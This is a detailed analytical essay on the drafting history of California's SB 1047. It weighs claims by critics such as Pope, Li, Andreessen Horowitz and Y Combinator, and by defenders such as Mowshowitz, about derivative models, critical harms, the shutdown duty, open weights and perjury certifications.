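The California Legislature's enrolled text also contains an apparent drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every fine-tune costing $10 million or less, including those that remove safeguards. Mowshowitz told readers that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes below $10 million, which differs from the clause's wording but is almost certainly what the drafters meant.

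A court would probably have followed the evident purpose. The original developer also had a separate duty, with no minimum cost, to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications. Still, the clause confused professional readers. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, but the text made that number the maximum.

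### Where the repair came from

The 5 June text resembles Mowshowitz's proposal closely enough to suggest a connection. It used the percentage he had recommended a month earlier, and he wrote that it was "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". Wiener, the bill's author, had also answered a question from him about federal law. But the legislators left out the second half of his proposal, the cap of 10^26 operations, and the resemblance doesn't show that he persuaded them.

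The idea could also have reached the bill's drafters more directly, through Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He had made a similar suggestion before Mowshowitz published his May post, which quotes a critic's response to Hendrycks. The Center's Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, so Hendrycks had much easier access to the drafters than a newsletter writer did. Wiener's office could also have acted on the critics' complaints without help from either man.

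Mowshowitz may well have helped to get the flaw fixed, but no source shows that he or any other newsletter writer caused the change. The Assembly committee's discussion of fine-tuning relies on technical estimates and does not mention a newsletter. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits the August changes to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders", a description broad enough to cover almost anyone.

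### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

Charles Foster, an AI researcher, had told Hendrycks that a limit on additional training would not be enough. In his example, developer A wants to release a safe model, but developer B might release an unsafe one, and developer C might then cheaply combine the two. Foster argued that this possibility should not stop A from releasing its model, because A would not be at fault. His objection applied to the spring text, which counted a combination of a model with other software as a derivative. C would not need to do any training, so a limit based on training would never shift responsibility away from A.

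Mowshowitz acknowledged that he might not have noticed this case without Foster. He proposed changing the comparison used to decide whether a model had enabled a harm, so that A would not be blamed merely because C had picked A's model over another safe one. B had trained its own model and would answer for it. He was also willing to add a clause about combinations if necessary. The 5 June text changed the comparison much as he wanted, but the Assembly committee replaced that part of the bill two weeks later.

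Under the final text, if someone combined a covered model with another program or model, the resulting harm counted only if the covered model had made a material difference to what the other component could do. This would have protected the covered model's developer if the other model could have done the damage without it.

The exclusion would not have applied if A's model supplied something that B's lacked. For example, B's model might design a weapon well but plan poorly, while A's model could organize the purchases and the work. Even then, A would have been at fault only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and it could have argued that it could not have foreseen a model that did not exist when it released its own. This answers most of Foster's objection, although A might have had to make the argument in court.

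## What counted as a catastrophic harm

In the spring of 2024, SB 1047's definition of a "hazardous capability" set out the catastrophes that developers had to guard against. A model had such a capability if someone could use it to bring about any of four harms, whether or not anyone had done so. The California Legislature's print of 16 April listed the four:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
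- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of "comparable severity"

The bill never defined "mass casualties", and Mowshowitz didn't think this mattered. "Critical infrastructure" covered any system whose loss would have a debilitating effect on safety, public health or economic security in California. The second and third harms counted only financial damage, so a cyberattack that killed hundreds of hospital patients but caused $50 million in damage could have qualified only under the fourth.

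The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This condition protected developers from blame for harms people could already cause without such models. Mowshowitz conceded two large flaws in May. The first was the loophole for derivative models, and the second was in this condition.

### Pope's calculation

Quintin Pope, one of the critics who had spotted that loophole, argued that the $500 million figure would in effect ban any open model that improved on the best one available. He started from the FBI's figure of about $12.5 billion in damage from cybercrime in 2023, and supposed that the damage would stay at that level and that about 5 percent of cybercriminals would use the most capable open model. Five percent of $12.5 billion is $625 million, and Pope stressed that the model would be over the limit even if it did not increase the damage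 at all. A share of 4 percent would be enough to reach $500 million.

Mowshowitz replied that most cybercrime was not on the list. The second harm required an attack on critical infrastructure, so a phishing scam would not count, even if it took $500 from each of a million people. The third required the model to act autonomously, so it would not cover a fraudster who has a model write his emails, because he is committing the crime himself.

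The bill's text supports Mowshowitz on this example, partly for reasons he did not give. Pope added up the crimes of thousands of unconnected people, but the clause on cyberattacks counted only "related" incidents together. Pope also assumed that the model adds nothing, which works against him. If criminals could do the same damage with older models that the bill did not cover, the damage was no harder to cause without a covered model, so the capability did not count as hazardous. That was a good answer in May 2024, when there were probably no covered models, but it would have become weaker once the criminals' alternatives were covered models too.

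But some of the $12.5 billion could have counted. Mowshowitz told readers that only damage to critical infrastructure itself counted, but the clause covered damage done "through" attacks on it. If hackers shut down a power company, its customers' losses would have counted too. Pope did not estimate how much cybercrime involved such attacks.

Pope's argument was stronger for the third harm, because that harm did not require the incidents to be related. If fraudsters left a model to run scams by itself, the losses from all the scams would count together on a plain reading. Pope's arithmetic would then work if the model had committed 5 percent of cybercrime autonomously and the scams would have been much harder without a covered model.

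### "Comparable severity"

The bill did not precisely define the fourth harm. Mowshowitz argued that it could not include all damage of $500 million, because then the bill would not have needed to mention critical infrastructure or autonomous crime. He took it to mean damage that was either especially acute, such as a very large riot, or well above $500 million. He thought scattered harms like medical errors and emailed malware would have to total at least billions of dollars, counting only harm that would not have happened otherwise.

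A reader objected below the post that the bill did not define "severity", which could plausibly mean cost. Another found Mowshowitz's argument fairly persuasive but wanted to hear from a lawyer. The first reader answered that an argument against an interpretation does not make it clearly wrong, and that a court could decide that a less alarming kind of harm became comparable once it cost more than $500 million. The reader argued that this interpretation would explain why the bill listed the other harms separately, and would leave the fourth category with no practical limit.

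Mowshowitz had the better reading. Courts generally try to give every part of a statute some effect, and often read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the other items. The first harm had no dollar figure, so severity could not simply mean cost. The fourth also covered only threats to "public safety and security", a phrase that does not naturally describe email fraud.

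But the reader was right that Mowshowitz had overstated how clear this was. He had written that the bill "very clearly" did not apply to $500 million of scattered harm, yet by his own account it might apply to scattered harm in the billions. On Pope's figures, 16 percent of cybercriminals would cause $2 billion of harm, which is a large but not absurd share. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had summarized the clause as "comparably severe threats" and did not say how to measure severity either.

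Mowshowitz called Pope's worry reasonable and suggested two clarifications. One would have required harm under the fourth heading to be acute and concentrated, and not a side effect of something beneficial. The other would have excluded general productivity gains, such as help with email, that happened to be useful to criminals. He offered both mostly as reassurance, since he did not expect courts to read the bill the way Pope feared.

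The catch-all came up again in August, when a reader of his guide imagined Governor Newsom using it against xAI's model Grok over a misleading political image. Another reader thought claiming $500 million in damage from this would be a stretch, and someone offered to bet that the courts would follow the text. The first reader instead proposed betting that the new state board would issue guidance about misinformation, which was more plausible but different from liability for a catastrophe.

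### Acme and Zenith

Mowshowitz explained the flaw in the comparison with two invented companies, Acme (unrelated to the Acme in his fine-tuning example) and Zenith. Each releases a covered model that can help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and criminals use both. If the bill's test were whether the attacks would have been harder without that particular model, Acme could say the criminals would have used Zenith's model, Zenith could say they would have used Acme's, and neither would be responsible.

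The spring text avoided this result by comparing the harm with a world that had no covered models. Both companies' models would then have a hazardous capability, but harmless models could also count as hazardous. Suppose a group building a weapon uses a covered model to run its payroll and schedule its meetings. The group would have more trouble organizing itself without any covered models, so the developer might be blamed for the weapon, even though the model provided no information about weapons and a safe rival would have done the payroll just as well.

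Mowshowitz proposed leaving safe models in the comparison by adding words to the effect of "other than access to other covered models that are known to be safe". Help with payroll would then not count, because a safe rival model could also provide it. Zenith still could not use Acme's model as an excuse if that model was dangerous too. He wrote that if the two models were equally useful for an attack, either both had a hazardous capability or neither did.

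The California Legislature's text of 5 June, which largely followed his proposal, compared the harm with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". But a model qualified for the exemption if its developer could give reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability, so each definition depended on the other. If Acme's and Zenith's models were both exempt, both stayed in the comparison world, where the attack was therefore no harder, so neither model was hazardous. If neither was exempt, both were removed from that world, so both were hazardous. The wording allowed either answer, although a court would presumably have looked at what the models could do.

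One reader, who had raised the problems of unlimited retraining and combined models with Mowshowitz, doubted that fixing such cases one by one would work and preferred a duty not to make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire by training or releasing a model. This duty is simpler and deals with the payroll case. But the outcome for Acme and Zenith would depend on which company released first, because the first release would make attacks easier and the second would add little. One dangerous release could therefore make later ones permissible.

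John Pressman, who shared the critics' concern about open releases, suggested weighing a model's benefits against its harms. He argued that criminals benefit from any general technology, as everyone else does, so a fixed limit on harm mostly limits how much impact the technology can have. Pope had made a similar point, calling $500 million "absolute peanuts" relative to the whole economy. Even one supporter of the bill, writing on an effective altruism forum, thought the bar for massive harm was somewhat too low.

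Mowshowitz agreed that rules against major harm tend to become rules against major activities, but he thought people were reading this one too broadly. He also worried that a regulator would weigh costs against benefits after a release, when nobody could take back the model's weights. He was willing to let developers choose a cost-benefit test if they did it before release and still documented the model's hazardous capabilities.

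### The final definition

The redraft in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) removed the term "hazardous capability", the exemption and the comparison. It counted any "critical harm" that a covered model "caused or enabled". It added mass casualties to the second and third harms, so the attack on the hospital would now count as a cyberattack.

In the spring, two venture capitalists spread a claim that open-source developers could be liable if a model repeated knowledge that was easy to find on Google. Mowshowitz rejected this, and he was right because the bill then included a comparison with what people could already do. The committee later replaced that comparison with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

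The redraft did less to resolve the payroll case. A model that helps a group organize itself arguably "enables" what the group does, and the bill no longer included a test of how much harder the harm would have been to cause without the model. In August legislators changed the phrase to "caused or materially enabled". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that a developer would not be liable if a bad actor could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily and the developer's model did not help. Mowshowitz took "materially" to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome". That reading would exclude payroll, but taken literally it would also let Zenith return to the excuse he had warned about in May, that its model made no difference because Acme's was available.

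The California Legislature's enrolled text did not define "materially", but it excluded three kinds of harm:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model
- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially (the rule that met most of Charles Foster's objection)
- harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable

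The first exclusion kept part of the old comparison. Zenith could not qualify for it by showing that Acme's covered model gave out the same information, even if Acme's model was considered safe. But Zenith could point to models below the thresholds that the public could easily use, so the exclusion would have broadened as cheaper models improved.

The words "ordinary person" were added in August and made the bill stricter. The supporters' overview gave the example of an expert who makes a bioweapon by piecing together obscure virology papers, which the bill was meant to count as a critical harm. A reader of Mowshowitz's guide thought this set the bar too low for cyberattacks, because ordinary people cannot write good computer viruses but plenty of experts can. The reader feared that the bill would make it illegal to release any competent model whose safeguards users could bypass. Such a release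 would have been illegal only if it also created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but the reader was right that the exclusion would have given the model little protection.

The definitions of the harms also changed. A cyberattack now counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, so Pope's email-writing model was even further from meeting the second definition. The third now required a model acting with limited human oversight, actual injury or loss, and a crime involving at least gross negligence. A model running scams largely by itself could still meet that definition, because it included "property loss".

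Mowshowitz's May proposals had mixed results:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adjust the $500 million for inflation | Adopted on 5 June, with yearly adjustments from 2026 |
| Keep safe covered models in the comparison | A version adopted on 5 June; removed on 20 June with the comparison itself |
| Require "comparable" harm to be acute and concentrated | Not adopted, though the June texts added the word "grave" |
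| Exclude general gains in productivity | Not adopted; "materially enabled" covers much of the same ground |
| Allow a cost-benefit test as an alternative | Not adopted |

In his August guide, Mowshowitz summarized a critical harm as "$500m+ in damages or mass casualties", which is close to the misconception he had corrected in May. Later in the guide, he made the opposite mistake when explaining the clause, treating autonomous crime as a kind of damage to critical infrastructure, although the third harm covered such crime against any target.

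## Whether the shutdown duty banned open models

SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so critics argued that the duty would stop them from publishing a covered model's weights. Whether the critics were right depended on which copies the developer had to be able to shut down, and legislators rewrote that part of the definition of "full shutdown" three times.

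| Text (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | The model and "all copies and derivative models" on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person" | Unclear, probably outside |
| 5 June | The same, but on computers held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and not copies under standard licenses | Outside |
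| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear, probably outside |
| 19 August to the final text | Training, "a covered model controlled by a developer", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Outside |

In the phrase about custody and control, the drafters presumably meant "person" to refer to the developer. But the bill defined the word so broadly that a literal reader of the California Legislature's text of 8 April could conclude that a developer had to be able to stop every copy in private hands anywhere. Nearly every computer is in somebody's possession, so the phrase would then exclude almost nothing. Even the literal reading would have blocked only open models without a certificate, because the duty ended once a developer had certified its model as safe.

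On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". The mention of clusters could have caused trouble for the many people who run downloaded models on rented servers. But the new text also excluded any model obtained under a license granted without discretion or separate negotiation, as standard open licenses are. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented this exclusion as an answer to open-source advocates' worries. The California Chamber of Commerce found it hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The wording was awkward, but it dealt with the case the advocates had raised.

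Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried to simplify the definition but made it less clear. The words "controlled by a developer" now limited only the derivatives, not "a covered model". The committee had also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so "a covered model" could be read as only the developer's original, which would leave downloaded copies outside the duty. But it could also be read as the model wherever it runs. Removing the limited duty exemption made this ambiguity more important, because the shutdown duty now applied to every covered model, including those judged safe.

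The committee's analysis supports the narrower reading. According to the analysis, the amendment was meant to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, and a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. Courts often consult such analyses when a statute is unclear. On 19 August legislators settled the question by adding "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model" as well.

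### What Andreessen Horowitz and Li claimed

Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter in late June saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI". On 2 August the firm complained to Wiener that the "kill switch", the critics' name for the shutdown duty, would place excessive burdens on new models. Fei-Fei Li made the best-known version of the argument four days later, in an essay for Fortune (2024). She wrote that the bill required all models above a threshold to include a kill switch, and that people would hesitate to build on programs that might be deleted. She said this would "devastate the open-source community". The 20 June definition was in force on all three dates.

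Li feared that developers would be able to control downloaded copies of their models, whereas other critics said that developers couldn't control them, and so could not comply and would not publish. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized her point as a worry that nobody would build on a model that could be made inoperative. But anyone who has saved a model's weights can go on using them whatever the developer does. A developer required to keep a working shutdown switch would have had to keep the weights private, so there would have been no downloaded copies to disable.

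A shutdown meant only that a model stopped operating, so "deleted" was also the wrong word for it. The June text did let the attorney general seek a court order to delete a model, but only against the person responsible for a violation, and only after harm or an imminent threat.

As of 6 August, Li's premise was a possible reading of an ambiguous clause, though not the best one, and her conclusion did not follow from it. The clause's meaning does not depend on the fact that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company or that Nancy Pelosi later cited her in opposing the bill.

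### The rebuttals

Mowshowitz wrote in his guide of 20 August that developers did not have to shut down copies outside their control, so open models were getting a "special exemption" from a safety rule that applied to everyone else. He called the claim that the duty banned open models "pure misunderstanding or fabrication" and said that anyone making it was misinformed or lying.

He was right about the definition he quoted, but its decisive words had been in the official text for only one day. The guide does not mention that those words were new, and it omits them from its list of the August amendments. It was unfair to call anyone a liar for making the claim in July, when the definition was different.

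"Special exemption" describes the clause's effect more accurately than its wording. The clause didn't mention open models. It would have required every developer to be able to stop the copies it controlled, which normally means all copies for a company that never publishes its weights. An open developer would have had the same duty for copies on its own servers, but none for copies elsewhere. Mowshowitz did not think this was good for the world. He pointed out that nobody could stop a published model if that ever became necessary.

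*Lies and deception*, Lovely's joint article with Transformer, also called the claim false, both when Andreessen Horowitz made it and when Li did. It relied on Wiener's statement that the bill had "never required" developers to keep shutdown capabilities over derivatives they no longer controlled, and that an amendment had made this "crystal clear". "Never" is too strong because the April text did not say whose control mattered. "Crystal clear" is fair for derivatives from June onward, but the June text had a separate item for "a covered model", which was the problem. The article did not quote the definition or give the date of any version, so readers could not have discovered this from the article.

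Brookings was more careful about Li. It noted that when she wrote, the bill's text said "a covered model" without qualification, which would seem to include published models, and it concluded that whether she had misrepresented the bill was "more ambiguous". That verdict is right for 6 August, but Mowshowitz and Lovely's flat verdict of "false" is correct from 19 August onward.

But Brookings was wrong to say that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control. The 5 June text came close, though it also mentioned cluster operators, and the April text referred only to "a person".

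The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, answered Li more cautiously than any of the others. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, he wrote that "as I understand the latest version", the kill switch did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. That was the better reading of the bill in early August.

The claim persisted after the August amendment. After the bill passed, the law professor Mark Lemley explained the industry's concerns in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He said that companies releasing open code could not ensure that an "off switch" worked, and that compliance would remain a significant burden despite the amendments. The first point was true but no longer mattered, because the final text didn't require companies to ensure this.

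### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Other critics could make their case against the bill without the shutdown clause. From the spring onward, the bill also directed developers to "refrain" from putting a covered model into public use if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might only mean trying their best, and in June it changed the wording to a plain prohibition. The California Legislature's enrolled text also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing such risks, and did not limit this duty to derivatives under the developer's control.

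This duty applied to both open and closed models, but it would probably have been harder to meet with an open one. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, while one that publishes them has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. According to Brookings, removing them from the leading open models of the day took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes' work.

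Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, based his objection on this problem. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, published on 23 August, Brooks (2024) described the shutdown duty as part of "earlier drafts". This was imprecise, because the bill kept the duty for copies a developer controlled, but it shows that a critic could oppose the bill without claiming that the duty banned open models. He conceded that nothing in the bill expressly prohibited open technology, but objected that developers had to protect models against misuse and modification, and to make a model's actions traceable to it. He compared the traceability requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

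Brooks overstated both duties. The protections had to be "reasonable", a word he left out when he quoted the clause. Mowshowitz noted that the duty to make actions traceable also required reasonable care, not perfection. Brooks overstated even more when he said that developers had to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their model, even after $10 million of modification.

But he had found a clause with the same defect as the June shutdown definition. The enrolled text required protections for "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The phrase "controlled by the developer" might limit only the derivatives, so the developer would have to protect the model itself wherever it was. Legislators had fixed this ambiguity in the shutdown definition but not here. The consequences would have been milder in this clause, because a court would not have considered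 an impossible protection "reasonable".

Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, had made a broader version of the objection two months earlier. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said on 19 June that the bill made developers liable for "the downstream use or modification of their models". Under the bill's text at the time, this was true for modifications using up to 25 percent of the original computing, and only if the result was one of the listed catastrophes. The claim leaves out those limits, so it sounds as if a developer would be liable for anything a customer did.

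### Release and deployment

Jeremy Howard opposed regulating the publication of model weights. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published on 17 June, Howard (2024) objected that SB 1047 used "deploy" and "release" without defining them. He proposed defining release as giving a model's weights and code to somebody else, and deployment as running a system that uses them, whether inside a company or for the public.

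He argues that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody deploys it by connecting its output to the world, for example through a chatbot or a program that sends messages. The weights are a list of numbers, and running the model only multiplies them by other numbers to produce more numbers. He concludes that a law regulating only deployment could prevent harm without affecting open models. Regulating release would instead fall mainly on open developers, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without releasing them.

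Howard made a similar objection to the shutdown duty, because it required a shutdown capability before training began, when there was nothing yet to shut down. He acknowledged that a company might connect a model to outside systems during training, but he would have treated that as an internal deployment.

The missing definitions mattered less than he suggested. In the text he was discussing, the rule against launching a dangerous model referred to its "commercial, public, or widespread use" and contained neither of the two undefined words. That phrase was itself unclear, because publishing a file of weights is not obviously a "use" of a model. Three days after his article, an amendment did the opposite of what he had recommended. It changed the rule to cover making a model "available for commercial or public use", which plainly includes publishing the weights.

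Howard also argued that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, and that if it were read broadly enough to cover them, it would block large open models entirely. The bill defined an AI model as something whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". He thought this excluded base models, which are trained to predict missing words and not yet adapted to a particular task. That reading was strained, because the definition required only that the outputs could have an influence, and text can. Howard later added a note saying that the Assembly committee had told him the definition was a drafting error and was meant for whole systems, not models. The final bill used it to define "artificial intelligence" in general and still regulated models.

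Howard's underlying proposal, to regulate deployment, is harder to dismiss. Regulators can test a deployed system as people will actually use it, and laws against theft, fraud and other crimes already apply to whoever runs it. But someone who turns a published model into a weapon won't obey a rule about deployment, and by the time the police find him, nobody can recall the weights. Although he does the final harm, the developer may still have been careless in publishing the model.

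Howard used the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese open model, to show that a developer cannot control what others do with its model, and that people outside China benefit from this. Qwen 2 had told users that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were lies. Other developers used about 0.03 percent of the original training time to make a version called Dolphin, which described the camps in detail. A supporter of the bill could reply that if a few hours of training can undo a model's censorship, they can also undo its refusal to help with a weapon, and that a developer should consider this before publishing the model.

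### A limit on how capable open models could be

Dean Ball took up the same concern after the August amendments. In Hyperdimensional, he called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and did not mention the shutdown clause. He thought the liability rules would make open models "challenging, if not impossible" at future frontiers. This fits the bill's text much better than his February claim that it would outlaw all new open models. A developer could publish a model but would not know whether it had been careful enough until a court ruled.

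Ball gave several reasons. The duty of reasonable care covered versions that other developers had fine-tuned. Safeguards against those versions might make a model perform worse, and the bill did not say how much performance a developer had to give up. Developers would also have to report the remaining risks to the attorney general each year, and Ball expected this to force open developers to describe their models as less secure. He feared this would amount to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it has been.

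That fear went beyond the text, whose test was carelessness. Mowshowitz answered the point about performance by noting that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits. Ball also wrote that people could trick nearly any existing model into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and he treated that as a critical harm without mentioning how much harm the attack had to cause. But his main point about uncertainty still holds, because a flexible standard leaves the hardest cases to a jury.

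Mowshowitz accepted more of this than his list of "false claims" suggests. He wrote that the bill would slow AI down if a company wanted to publish a model's weights but could not do so with reasonable care because the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. In that case, "the model or its weights might now not be released". He named Meta as the company most likely to be affected. He said open models would suffer more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous. In effect, he accepted a limit on how capable an open release could be, and he thought it was a good rule.

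He narrowed the case by reading "materially enabled" to mean that an open model would be safe to publish if it added little to what criminals could already do. He also pointed out that users can trick closed models into misbehaving, and that developers should test closed models on that assumption. This reduces the gap between open and closed models, though the developer of a closed model can still fix the fault or cut off the user.

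Brookings briefly made a similar concession. It said the bill would make open-source AI more difficult if a jury found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and it thought a jury might. Both defenders added that existing law already punishes carelessness, so the bill would change little. But Mowshowitz himself valued the bill because public safety plans and a role for the attorney general would make carelessness easier to prove and to punish. A company willing to risk an ordinary lawsuit might therefore reasonably have decided not to publish its model under SB 1047.

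Correcting the critics about shutdown therefore did not settle this disagreement. The correction may even have helped their case, because a jury has reason to expect more caution before a developer publishes a model it cannot recall. Even without a duty to shut down other people's copies, the developer could have had to explain its decision to release the model.

Ball and Mowshowitz had fairly similar views of what the law would do. Ball wrote that if models became dangerous enough and a company published one anyway, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with the problem. But he wanted the state to wait for evidence that such models existed or soon would. Mowshowitz wanted the rule in place before anyone trained one, because a developer that learns of the danger after publishing the weights can do nothing about it.

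## Perjury, proof of safety and when the state could sue

SB 1047 let developers write their own safety plans and required them to report to the state on whether they had followed them. Until August 2024, the bill required them to do so under penalty of perjury, a felony in California. On that basis, Y Combinator warned in an open letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

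### What developers had to swear

Y Combinator's letter came out at about the same time as the 20 June amendment, and the bill contained perjury clauses both before and after it. The amended text, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, required a developer to certify its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and then every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certification. It had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked the company's compliance.

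Brookings explained that to convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person willfully stated something they knew to be false. Suppose a company's tests find no sign that its model could help with cyberattacks, so an officer certifies that it is unlikely to do so. A year later, criminals use the model to shut down a power grid. The officer made a bad prediction but did not commit perjury. It would be perjury if the tests had shown that the model could plan such an attack and the officer had knowingly reported the opposite.

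Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. Brian Chau had made a similar claim in the spring, that the bill would make it a felony "to make a paperwork mistake", and that was false too. The spring text protected developers who claimed the limited duty exemption by mistake if they acted in good faith, reported the error in time and stopped running the model until they complied with the ordinary rules.

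Wiener's first reply to Y Combinator also overstated his case. "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison," he said in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the 21 June edition of Politico's Playbook newsletter. But an officer who lied in a certification could have gone to prison. By 1 July he was more exact, writing in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury meant "an intentional lie" and did not include good-faith mistakes, incorrect predictions or harms resulting from a model.

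That was right. But in the same letter Wiener called Andreessen Horowitz "misleading" for saying the bill would impose criminal liability on developers "in some cases". The firm's statement was true, and Wiener conceded this when he added that the liability was limited to people who intentionally lied to the government. His real complaint was that the firm had implied startups were covered.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument than Y Combinator. In the introduction to its June interview with Anjney Midha, the firm said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state could lead to jail for perjury, which was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. Its letter of 2 August objected that officers would be swearing to judgment calls. Two honest engineers could give very different answers about how large a harm a model might "reasonably" cause, or how likely a safety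 protocol is to fail.

This is a fair objection to asking for such statements under oath. An officer might sign after hearing a colleague argue that the safeguards were too weak, and a prosecutor could later say the officer had known the certification was false. A conviction would still require proof that the officer had not believed it. The firm played down this protection by pointing out that the legal test is "willfulness", not intent, but by its own account willfulness includes knowledge of the relevant facts. It also feared prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", although the bill asked only about harms that the model might reasonably cause.

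The letter made one error about timing. It complained that developers would have to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury before putting them on the market. The June text had removed the only certification required before training, and the first remaining one was not due until 30 days after release.

Andreessen Horowitz's best point, which holds even if no one goes to jail, was that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, making the certifications less informative. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain amount, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. A state office reading a long list of remote risks might well miss the few that mattered.

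### How often prosecutors charge perjury

Mowshowitz gave the same legal answer as Wiener two months earlier, writing that developers need not worry unless they were "outright lying in their paperwork". He added that even liars would probably escape, because prosecutors almost never bring perjury charges. He put federal perjury prosecutions at 300 to 400 a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. In California, he wrote, there were nine convictions in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, and none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco.

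These figures appear to come from federal courts, but lying in a certification would have been a crime under state law, because the certifications would have gone to a California office. The first figure is explicitly federal, and the second probably is too, because the Northern District is a federal court district. Mowshowitz did not name a source for either figure, and he gave no figure for perjury cases in California's own courts, where county district attorneys bring most prosecutions.

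A low state figure would not have settled the matter either. One reader replied that when prosecutors already want to go after somebody, they turn to a crime that goes unpunished 99 percent of the time. Chau had similarly warned of "selective weaponization and harassment", and Brookings acknowledged the worry about an ambitious prosecutor.

Mowshowitz's own description supports them. He wrote that "an awful lot of people" commit perjury all the time, and that a prosecutor would need to be "really pissed off" to bring a case. If many people break a law and hardly any are charged, who gets charged depends largely on whom the prosecutor dislikes. The head of an AI company would be an obvious target after a disaster.

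Prosecutors would have to prove a knowing lie, which would protect an honest officer even if perjury cases were common. That requirement does not protect anyone from an investigation, which can be expensive and unpleasant even if it leads nowhere. The rarity of prosecutions also makes the clause less useful, because a penalty that prosecutors never use would not deter dishonest developers. In the same post, Mowshowitz listed ways the bill might prove too weak, and he called the perjury penalty "mostly meaningless" because prosecutors would so seldom use it.

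Legislators removed the perjury clause in August. Brookings said the state's ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government would apply instead, and doubted the change would make much difference. The California Legislature's final text still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement with almost the same contents, now addressed to the attorney general. So Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about judgment calls still applied to the final bill, but an honest officer no longer had to worry about a perjury charge.

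### Whether developers had to prove a model safe

Another common claim was that developers would have to prove their models safe, which nobody knows how to do. The bill never used the word "prove" for this, but its standard changed several times.

| Text (2024) | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| 7 February | To certify a model as safe, "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or came close to having one |
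| Spring, to 5 June | To claim the limited duty exemption, give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one |
| 20 June and 3 July | Write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| 19 August to the final text | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |

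The February wording was the easiest to mistake for a demand for proof. "Exclude the possibility" suggests near certainty, and "reasonably" only partly softens it. A critic who complained that month about having to prove a negative was exaggerating only slightly. Certification was also optional, like the exemption that replaced it.

By 5 June the bill contained a direct answer to the critics, that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The committee's markup of the 5 June text shows this line unchanged apart from its numbering. When Mowshowitz explained the term on 2 May, he relied on its use in auditing and quoted an explanation from the AI model Claude, which he would hardly have needed if the bill had contained its own. The line probably entered the bill on 16 May or 5 June, and it would be unfair to hold it against anyone who wrote before then.

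Claude said that reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and Mowshowitz said this matched his own understanding. The reading was sensible, but neither he nor Claude is a legal authority, and a developer planning a training run in April would have wanted a firmer definition.

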